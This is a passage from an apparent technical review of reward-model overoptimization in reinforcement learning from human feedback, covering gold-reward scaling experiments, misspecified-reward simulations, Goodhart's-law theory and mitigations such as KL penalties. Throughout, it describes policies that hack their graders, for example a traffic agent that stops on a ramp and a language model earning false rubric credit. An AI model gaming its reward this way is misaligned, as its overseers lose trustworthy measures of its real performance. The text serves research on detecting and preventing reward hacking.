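A theorem can bound how far the true reward might fall while the proxy reward rises, but researchers need an experiment with a known true reward to find out when it does fall. Using human judgments to measure the true reward would cost too much, because the differences are small and each curve needs many points. Most later measurements therefore follow Gao and colleagues, who used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters.

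### The gold-reward design

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. The experiment had three steps.

1. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the answer with the higher gold score counted as the better one. This gave 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which the researchers kept for testing.
2. Proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters trained on the other 90,000.
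3. The researchers optimized a policy against one proxy at a time, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and tracked both scores as the KL divergence from the starting policy grew.

The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs, so all but the largest proxies were smaller than the policy they scored. The labels contain no mistakes, because the gold score defines which answer is better. A proxy is therefore weak only because it is small or was trained on little data, whereas in weak-to-strong training the labels themselves are weak. The design also omits any gap between what labelers choose and what they really want, which Gao and colleagues describe as its main limitation.

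One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The policy had 1.2 billion parameters and the proxy 12 million. The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for a single prompt are noisy, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

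### The two curves and where they peak

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward, measured from the starting policy's average, follows

- best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The numbers a and b come from fitting the curve to the data separately for each method. A larger a means a faster rise, and a larger b means an earlier decline.

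The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). At twice that distance, the policy is back to its starting quality. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b log d, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b × d. The policy is back to its starting quality at about 2.7 times that distance.

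The exponent makes the reinforcement learning peak very sensitive to b. Suppose a is 1 and b falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The best-of-n peak moves from a KL divergence of 1 to about 1.6, while the reinforcement learning peak moves from about 7 to about 20. A slightly better grader therefore allows much more training before the true reward peaks, but a small error in estimating b also causes a large error in the predicted peak.

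The evidence is better for the best-of-n formula than for the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10. They picked the reinforcement learning formula after trying several others. That formula can't be right near zero KL divergence, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

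They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which kept growing roughly in proportion to d. A developer who sees only that score cannot tell that the true reward has peaked.

Reinforcement learning also needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain or loss in gold reward. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward. KL divergence is thus a poor way to compare methods. Some changes to a policy increase it without affecting either reward, and a small, targeted change can alter behavior a lot.

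### The same rise and fall in other settings

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the pattern with public models, using a policy of 1.4 billion parameters, smaller proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion, and a gold model of 7 billion. In some runs they also flipped 25% of the labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

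Rafailov and colleagues found a rise and fall of similar shape in direct preference optimization (DPO). They used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted their data with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, which is the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so we can't tell from those data which of the two is better.

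The pattern also appears when the reward comes from a list of criteria instead of a single learned score. In a run on medical prompts in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31%. By step 600 the proxy score had reached 72%, while the gold score had fallen from its peak. On science prompts the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

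### Larger reward models and more comparisons

With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters, b fell by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every proxy size, so a larger proxy delays and raises the peak without speeding up the early gains. They interpreted the fall in b as greater robustness to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

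More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a test loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, and four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684. One pass over 8,000 gave 0.655, so the improvement came mainly from new comparisons, not from more training.

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, and their policy had 4 billion, so no proxy was larger than the policy. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192. The highest gold reward reached with each proxy grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of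 comparisons.

Their explanation treats the true reward of each possible answer as a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The gain over the starting policy then can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The best of N draws from a bell curve lies about σ × √(2 log N) above the average, and M comparisons carry information about at most 2M answers. Once K is larger than about log(pM), further optimization has nothing left to learn from the data and risks chasing the proxy's errors.

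Returns diminish quickly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. The square-root fit is good (R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy), though log M does nearly as well there (0.990). The tests clearly favored the square root only for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels. Aouad and colleagues also reweighted stored answers by the tilting formula and got similar results, but they didn't train a policy.

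### Large policies against a small grader

In one test, Gao and colleagues used policies far more capable than their reward model. They optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy reward model. They expected the larger policy, with 500 times as many parameters as the reward model, to overoptimize substantially faster.

The larger policy did not overoptimize more than the smaller one. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less before its peak. It also moved less from its starting point in the same number of training steps. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter proxy, which is half the size of the larger policy and more than twice the size of the smaller one.

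They conclude that a larger policy doesn't put more optimization pressure on the reward model. One of their hypotheses is that reinforcement learning only reweights the answers a policy already gives, so extra size just provides a better starting point. On that view, two policies at the same KL divergence exploit a grader equally if overrated answers are about equally common among their outputs. This is plausible for errors that take no skill to produce, like the tornado answer, but less plausible for errors that require a persuasive false argument.

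The researchers warn that they tried only two policy sizes. They also say that their models are not powerful enough to manipulate a grader deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that are. The gold model has 6 billion parameters, the same as the larger policy, so the experiment could not have detected work too good for that model to judge.

### Hand-written rewards and sudden failures

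In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) got the opposite result with a different kind of grader. They trained agents in simulations of highway traffic, pandemic policy and blood-sugar control, and in the Atari game Riverraid. Each simulation had a true reward, and the researchers wrote nine faulty versions in total by hand. The grader was therefore a fixed formula, so its ability could not be compared with the policy's.

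Pan and colleagues made the policy networks 100 to 10,000 times larger, depending on the simulation. For five of the nine faulty rewards, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell abruptly at a certain size as the policy switched to a different strategy. They call these abrupt shifts phase transitions.

In one traffic simulation, the true goal is a short average commute time and the proxy is a high average speed. Smaller policies merge their car onto the highway, which slows the other cars slightly. Larger policies stop the car on the ramp so that the many cars on the highway never have to brake. This raises the average speed, but it also raises the average commute time because the stopped car never arrives.

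How often the true reward fell depended on the kind of mistake in the proxy reward. It fell in one of four cases where the proxy had the right goals but the wrong weights, and in three of four where the proxy replaced a goal with a different quantity, such as using speed instead of commute time. It also fell in the ninth case, where the proxy covered only the traffic near the merge. In most of the simulations, proxy and true reward were positively correlated even after training, so a good correlation at the start doesn't rule out a collapse in true reward.

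The experiments also varied capability through training length and precision of control. In Riverraid, when the proxy reward put too little weight on smooth flying, the true reward didn't drop as networks grew, but it rose and then fell with longer training, as in the gold-reward experiments. In the traffic simulation, policies that could control their cars more precisely earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward.

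Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that people had checked. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and random guessing would score 50%.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict:

- Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence. Pan and colleagues compared them after training, so a large network that had moved further toward the proxy's optimum would look worse.
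- The language models began with broad abilities, and the larger one was better at the true task from the start. The agents learned their tasks by pursuing the faulty reward.
- A learned proxy fits the true reward reasonably well on ordinary answers and goes wrong elsewhere. Some of the hand-written formulas are best satisfied by a strategy that fails the true goal.
- Gao and colleagues tried sizes only five times apart. A sudden change at some other size wouldn't have shown up.

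Pan's results therefore apply better to a grader with a built-in mistake that takes a capable policy to exploit, and Gao's to a learned reward model with errors that any policy will find by sampling.

### Later evidence on policy size

Later experiments gave mixed results. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) trained language models against an evaluator that accepts or rejects their solutions. A 1.5-billion-parameter model exploited the evaluator's weaknesses at a rate of 8%, while base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families exploited them at rates of 45% to 50%. Hacking appeared only in models that could also predict what the evaluator would accept, which suggests a threshold like those in the simulations.

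*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) put language models into simple grid worlds with faulty rewards and found that the hacking persisted as models grew to 14 billion parameters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters using lists of criteria and found that they exploited a weak grader at similar rates.

*SpecBench* (2026) reports the opposite trend among coding agents that can see some of the tests their program has to pass. Nearly all models did well on the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap was smaller for stronger models, though never zero. A capable model may write a working program as easily as one that only passes the visible tests, while a weak model may be able to write only the latter.

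In the DPO experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, the 1-billion-parameter model moved further from its starting point than the 6.9-billion-parameter model and overoptimized almost at once. It also relied much more on simple features such as answer length. But a DPO model is in effect its own reward model, so the policy and the reward model grow together, and the experiments provide little evidence about a strong policy trained against a weak reward model.

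Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) varied the sizes of the grader and the policy separately in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. A 32-billion-parameter gold model, trained on Reddit votes for short stories, labeled data for graders of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which read two stories and name the better one. The researchers then trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the current policy writes new pairs and the grader picks the winners. They converted the gold model's verdicts into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

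With a 4-billion-parameter grader that answered directly, larger policies got higher gold ratings, and the best-rated run overall paired this grader with an 8-billion-parameter policy. With a grader of the same size that reasoned before answering, the 8-billion policy still had the highest peak rating, but it peaked at about step 130 and then declined. The 4-billion policy peaked at about step 320, and the two smaller policies peaked near the end of the 460 steps.

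Raychev and colleagues measured time in training steps, so their result isn't necessarily the faster overoptimization that Gao and colleagues expected and didn't find. A policy that changes faster would peak after fewer steps even if its peak lay at the same KL divergence. Raychev and colleagues don't claim to know the mechanism.

### Accuracy and usefulness as a grader

Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and training data, and they found weak evidence for this. If it held generally, a developer could tell from held-out loss alone how far to trust a reward model.

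Raychev and colleagues found that a more accurate grader does not always train a better policy. Graders that reasoned before answering were more accurate on held-out pairs of human stories at every size, but graders that answered directly produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched settings. Within a single grader's training, a version with 79.2% accuracy also trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. The two kinds of grader were trained by different methods, so reasoning may not explain the difference between their policies.

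The location of a proxy's errors may matter more than their number. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) built proxies directly from a known gold reward by reversing the scores of a chosen share of answers. When it reversed the scores of the best answers, results looked acceptable at small KL divergence but collapsed as the divergence grew. A proxy that ranked the best answers correctly was enough for training.

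### The KL penalty

The standard protection against overoptimization is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues tested it with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. For a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. It also made training settle at a smaller divergence, which they compare to stopping early. They left the penalty out of their other reinforcement learning runs and caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

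Coste and colleagues found much the same trade-off. With a 44-million-parameter proxy and noisy labels, a penalty of 0.2 prevented overoptimization but cost a lot of performance. They did better with an ensemble of five reward models trained on the same data from different random starting points. The policy received either the lowest of the five scores or their average minus a charge for disagreement:

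reward = average score − λ × variance of the scores

With either rule, a penalty of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss of performance. The ensemble works as long as the five models make different mistakes, which isn't guaranteed. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), an ensemble of reward models trained on different parts of the data kept giving higher scores while the agents' true success rate fell.

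*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains why limiting a policy's distance from its starting point is a crude safeguard. A limit loose enough to allow every answer the reward model scores reliably also allows answers it scores unreliably. The paper's method estimates which answers the reward model can score reliably, and it avoided overoptimization at distances where the KL penalty failed.

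*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as limiting the damage a faulty proxy can do without repairing the proxy. Some recent large training runs omit the penalty, particularly those with rule-based rewards, but according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it is still the most popular safeguard in training on human preferences.

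A penalty can also be too strong. Raychev and colleagues tried five penalty strengths in online DPO, and the weakest reached the highest peak gold rating, 1,122, compared with 357 for the strongest. Over the 260 steps, the stronger penalties prevented improvement that the policy could still have gained from the grader.

### Flaws in the gold reward

All these curves measure loss of quality by the gold model's scores, and the gold model can be wrong too. In the riddle about the holes, the best of 30,000 answers was a pothole, which got a gold score of 0.55, higher than the score for a sponge.

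The story experiments of Raychev and colleagues show the same problem on a larger scale. Their gold model agreed with the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human stories, but nobody checked its judgment of the policies' stories against people's. In one highly rated run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and grader, 94% of the stories opened with the same line. A different model with 235 billion parameters compared the best stories from policies trained by the two kinds of grader. It preferred the stories from policies trained by direct-answer graders in only 42 of 80 cases, which is consistent with chance.

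## Mathematical theories of optimizing an imperfect reward

The simplest theory of an imperfect reward can't explain why the true reward fell in the gold-reward experiments. It treats each answer's proxy score as the true reward plus random noise that has nothing to do with the answer's quality. If both follow bell curves centered on zero, answers with a given proxy score have an average true reward of

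proxy score × V ÷ (V + N)

where V is the variance of the true reward and N the variance of the noise. If V is 1 and N is 0.25, answers with a proxy score of 3 have an average true reward of 3 × 1 ÷ 1.25 = 2.4. The other 0.6 points are noise, because picking high scores also picks lucky ones. Answers that score 6 average 4.8. The true reward lags behind the proxy but keeps rising for as long as the proxy does. Gao and colleagues point out that noise of this kind alone therefore can't produce a curve that turns down.

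### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind the law, which Gao and colleagues apply to reward models.

Regressional Goodhart comes from the noise in the formula above. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone, which would give a team good players but not the best ones. This kind seems the easiest to handle, since anyone who knows the two variances can use the formula to discount each score.

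Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization leaves the range in which the proxy was accurate. Suppose an answer of x hundred words has a true quality of x − 0.1x², which peaks at 500 words. A reward model trained only on answers of 50 to 150 words could learn the line 0.1 + 0.8x, which is within 0.025 of the true quality in that range. At 1,000 words, the line gives a score of 8.1, but the true quality is 0, which is worse than the 0.9 of a 100-word answer. Gao and colleagues expect extremal Goodhart to cause most of the decline in their curves.

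Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. Long answers may be better only because informative answers tend to be long. A policy that pads its answers then raises its score without improving them. Padding alone makes the true reward lag behind the score, as noise does. The true reward falls if padding also makes answers worse, for example by crowding out useful content under a length limit.

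Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that has its own goals and reacts to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the (possibly untrue) story of British authorities in colonial India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. A policy that could work out what its grader accepts, and aim for that instead of the task, would be acting like the breeders. Of the four kinds of Goodhart, only this one depends directly on how capable the policy is.

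### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

The noise formula assumes that very large errors almost never happen. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when they are less rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−kt) as t grows. A bell curve is light-tailed, while a distribution whose tail shrinks like 1/t³ is heavy-tailed.

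Their theorem assumes only that the starting policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed and have a finite average. Then, for any target score and any positive limit on the KL divergence from the starting policy, however small, some policy stays within the limit and has an average proxy score above the target.

The proof constructs such a policy. Take all answers that score above some high threshold t and raise their combined probability to c/t. This raises the average score by roughly c or more. If p is the starting probability of those answers, the cost in KL divergence is about

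(c ÷ t) × log(1 ÷ p)

The cost approaches zero as t increases if the tail is heavy, because log(1/p) then grows more slowly than t, but not if the tail is light. The table compares one tail of each kind at c = 10.

| Threshold t | New share of answers above t | KL divergence, tail 1/t³ | KL divergence, tail e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

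In the second row, the policy gives its old answers 99.99% of the time. Its proxy score has risen by at least 10 points, but its true reward has hardly changed, provided that the true reward is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, though the policy ends up about as good as it was before training.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty, the proxy score and the KL divergence would probably both keep growing instead, which could still let the true reward rise. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed value, as some developers do, because once the proxy score is large, the policy can gain more by making its rare hacks more extreme than by keeping its other answers good.

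Simple selection also fails when the noise is independent and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward. If a developer keeps only answers that score above a threshold, the average true reward returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes this effect as a negative correlation between the proxy and the goal among the highest scores. *Whether or Where?* (2026) calculates how fast this happens in best-of-n sampling. If the chance of an error above t falls like 1/t^ν, the gain over the starting policy eventually shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n^(1/ν). With ν = 2, quadrupling n then roughly halves the remaining gain.

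Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched automatically for token sequences with high scores. The best one was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, but the search covered only a tiny part of possible texts, and future reward models may behave differently.

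### Errors that depend on the answer

When the noise is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, training with a KL penalty raises the average true reward exactly as much as it would with a perfect grader and the same λ. The tilting formula multiplies an answer's probability by exp(λ × (true reward + noise)), which equals exp(λ × true reward) × exp(λ × noise). Because the noise is independent of the true reward, the second factor doesn't change the balance between good and bad answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward has no upper limit, its average then grows without limit as the penalty shrinks.

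Gao and colleagues nevertheless found that the true reward fell. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on the quality of the answer, though they don't rule out heavy-tailed errors in OpenAI's reward models.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows how dependence can hurt even when every distribution is a bell curve. It treats best-of-n sampling as a competition between the highest scores of correct answers and the highest scores of incorrect ones. Suppose a policy gives equal numbers of each. Correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, and incorrect ones score 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Then 76% of the answers that score above 1 are correct, but only 50% of those above 2 and 2% of those above 3. Incorrect answers supply nearly all of the extreme scores because their scores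 vary more. If both groups had a standard deviation of 1, 94% of the answers above 3 would be correct.

The paper also derives a warning sign that uses only the scores to estimate the risk of drawing too many samples. It is meant for graders whose scores separate correct from incorrect answers, and it may not work when incorrect answers score higher on average.

### Low average error and a poor policy

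A reward model can have a very low average error on its training answers and still lead to the worst possible policy, even if no score is extreme. Suppose the starting policy writes a bad answer with probability q. The reward model scores every other answer perfectly but scores this one just above the best answer. If the best answer is truly better by d, the average error is about q × d, which approaches zero as q does. But a policy that maximizes the score writes only the bad answer, so it does worse than the best policy by d. The argument assumes that training can find the bad answer.

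A KL penalty makes this harder but not impossible. By the tilting formula, if all other answers have equal scores, the policy gives the bad answer more than half the time once the reward model scores it β × log(1/q) above them. If β is 0.1 and q is one in a million, the required gap is about 1.4 points. An error of that size on one such answer adds 0.0000014 to the average error.

A small enough average error guarantees a good policy, but no achievable average error is small enough. The highest-scoring answer can be worse than the best one by at most twice the largest error on any single answer. That largest error is at most the average error divided by the starting probability of the rarest answer. Kwa and colleagues put the number of possible token sequences at more than 10^2000, so the rarest would have a probability below 1 in 10^2000.

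*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this gap. A proxy is reasonable under this definition if it correlates with the true reward on the behavior of a chosen starting policy. Such a proxy is hackable if a policy that maximizes it gets less true reward than the starting policy. The average-speed reward in the traffic simulation of Pan and colleagues meets both conditions, because high speed correlates with short commutes only while people drive normally.

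### Conditions that keep the true reward from falling

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the true reward. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the starting policy, and measure each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the starting policy. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) ÷ r

Here χ² (chi-squared) is the average ratio of new to starting probability over the new policy's answers, minus 1. The earlier density-ratio bound used the largest such ratio. The proof splits the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a part uncorrelated with it. The uncorrelated part adds at most the square-root term to the proxy gain, so the rest must come from the true reward.

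Suppose r is 0.9 and training raises the proxy by 2 standard deviations. If χ² is 5, the true reward rises by at least 1.1 standard deviations. If χ² is 25, the lower bound is −0.2, so the true reward may have fallen. A developer who can estimate r can stop training while the bound is still positive, but the bound may never be positive.

A χ² penalty blocks the heavy-tail construction whenever the scores have finite variance, because the average proxy score can then rise by at most √χ² standard deviations. Raising the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to 1% adds only about 0.15 to the KL divergence but about 100,000 to χ².

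In Laidlaw and colleagues' chatbot experiment, a larger reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one the proxy. Training without a penalty lowered the true reward from 16.4 to 9.2. With the best penalty strength for each method, it rose to 16.8 with KL and 16.9 with χ², a difference smaller than the spread between the KL runs. In tasks with many steps, what the penalty covered mattered more. For a simulated insulin controller, a penalty on changes in individual actions left the true reward no better than the starting policy's −72.6 (in thousands). Giving slightly less insulin at each step is a small change in each action, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far from the healthy range. A penalty on changes in the situations the controller reached, together with its actions, raised the true reward to −47.6, compared with −43.4 from training on the true reward itself.

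*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives a related guarantee for learning from a fixed set of comparisons with a χ² penalty. It bounds how far the learned policy falls short of a comparison policy. The main terms of the bound are proportional to √C × ε, where ε is the statistical error and C depends on the comparison policy.

Stopping training early is another option. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) treats each policy as a point in a many-sided solid and each reward as a direction. Training moves the policy in the proxy reward's direction until it reaches a face of the solid, then along that face. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises until the policy reaches the face, but may fall afterward.

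For example, suppose a policy starts with equal shares of correct, convincing wrong and plainly wrong answers, which a grader scores 0.90, 0.95 and 0.10. Moving the shares in the direction that raises the average score fastest increases the share of correct answers from 33% to 48%. The policy has then reached the boundary of the set of possible policies, because no plainly wrong answers are left. Moving along that boundary to raise the score further replaces correct answers with convincing wrong ones until none are correct.

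Their rule is to stop when the proxy gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the proxy's steepest possible gain, where θ is the largest angle the developer thinks possible between the two rewards. In the example, θ is 63 degrees and the threshold is 0.60. The gain is 0.67 before the wall and 0.04 along it, so training stops at the wall with 48% correct answers. In small simulated worlds, the true reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of experiments, and the rule prevented this every time. But it gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, and it offers no protection if the developer sets θ too small.

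Pessimism means subtracting a penalty from uncertain scores. Suppose the true reward has mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.25 for familiar answers and 4 for unfamiliar ones. A familiar answer with a score of 3 has an expected true reward of 2.4, while an unfamiliar one with a score of 4 has only 0.8. Subtracting one standard deviation of the noise changes the scores to 2.5 and 2, so the familiar answer now ranks higher. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that, in a model with linear rewards and normal distributions, correctly set pessimism does strictly better than best-of-n. The gain depends on knowing where the grader is unreliable.

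Limited search helps too. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) considers scores whose tails shrink like e^(−t^θ), where θ describes the tail. Tails with θ below 1 are heavy, though lighter than 1/t³. Best-of-n can then raise the score only by order (log n)^(1/θ), so it can't reach enormous scores at almost no KL divergence. This limits exploitation of the proxy but doesn't ensure that the true reward rises. When noise is independent and follows a bell curve, more samples help, but slowly. According to *Whether or Where?*, if the true reward varies continuously up to a maximum, the remaining distance to it shrinks like 1/√(log n). At that rate, halving the distance left at 100 samples takes 100 million samples.

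### Where the policy's capability enters

None of these results contains a measure of the policy's intelligence or size. Capability can enter only through the quantities they do contain.

| Result | What decides the outcome | Where capability can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | Spread of true reward and noise among the starting answers | The starting distribution |
| Heavy-tail theorem | How often the starting policy gets very high scores | The starting distribution; the theorem leaves open what training finds |
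| Low average error | Starting probability of the overrated answer | The starting distribution, and whether training can reach the answer |
| χ² bound | Correlation under the starting policy, and distance moved | The starting distribution, and how far training moves the policy |
| Stopping rule | Angle between proxy and true reward | Nowhere, since every possible policy counts as reachable |
| Best-of-n results | Tails of the scores, and n | The starting distribution; n sets the amount of search |

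Most of the failure results concern the policy that best satisfies the objective, as if training could always find it. A real policy may never write the answer that a theorem depends on. A more capable policy may be more likely to write it, and so may come closer to the theoretical worst case.

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter because graders reduce many different qualities to one score. A sound argument and a fabricated one can then score the same, and stronger search finds such cases. They don't prove a relationship between capability and hacking.

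Capability could matter by raising q in the formula β × log(1/q). Suppose a false proof would fool the grader, and a small model writes it once in a trillion answers (q = 10⁻¹²) while a large model writes it once in a thousand (q = 10⁻³). With β at 0.1, the grader has to overrate the proof by about 2.8 points before it makes up half of the small model's output, but only by 0.7 points for the large model. For an error that takes no skill to trigger, q might be about the same for both models, which would fit Gao and colleagues' finding that a larger policy did not overoptimize more.

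## Reinforcement learning against weaker AI graders

The theorems don't establish whether a real policy learns through training to give answers its grader overrates. Several experiments from 2026 test this by training a policy on the scores of one AI grader or checking program and using a better grader to track the policy's quality. In most of them, the training grader is weak only compared with the better one and may still be more capable than the policy.

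### Rubric graders in medicine and science

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so developers often grade answers with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. A grader model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. For example, an answer that meets criteria worth 6 points out of 10 gets a reward of 0.6.

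In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Scale AI trained the 7-billion-parameter chat model Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another used GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers compared both graders with the majority verdict of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). On Qwen's answers before this training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both. Most of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes were in the answer's favor. It wrongly credited 10% of the medical criteria and 20% of the scientific ones, compared with about 5% for GPT-OSS-120B.

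To measure how much of the policy's progress was false, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. They took the criteria that the grader credited at one checkpoint but not at the one before, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

If the grader newly credits criteria worth 20 points and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 8 of those points, the false-credit rate is 40%. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. These figures are conservative, because a criterion counts as false credit only if all three panel models reject it.

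The rate can also rise because the policy stops making real gains, even if it makes false ones no faster than before. That probably explains part of the rise here. For the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's own reward improved from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450.

On HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, the policy's score also rose and then fell when GPT-4o-mini was the grader. It went from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then down to 0.277 by step 450. The paper reports this loss as 25% of the earlier gain, though its own scores work out to 19%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. The peak gain with the weaker grader was about three quarters of the gain with the stronger one.

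GPT-4o-mini's own scores couldn't be used to decide when to stop training, since they were highest at or near the end. The researchers found a stopping signal that needs the rubric but no grader. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, stopping when they were closest gave a panel reward within 0.13% of the best.

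The researchers also had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each of 53,447 false credits, and sorted the descriptions into three types:

- The criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them (36%).
- The answer implied something that the criterion required it to state, or left out a required reason or qualification (35%).
- The answer covered the right topic or a related idea, but not the specific claim (29%).

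For example, one criterion requires the answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, and that this dilutes the blood. A grader that credits an answer stating only one of these makes the first kind of mistake. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same. These proportions also barely changed during training, so the policy wasn't discovering new kinds of trick.

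When the researchers repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The larger policies earned higher panel rewards, so they were better at the task, but a similar share of their new credit was false. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that a larger policy did not overoptimize more. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

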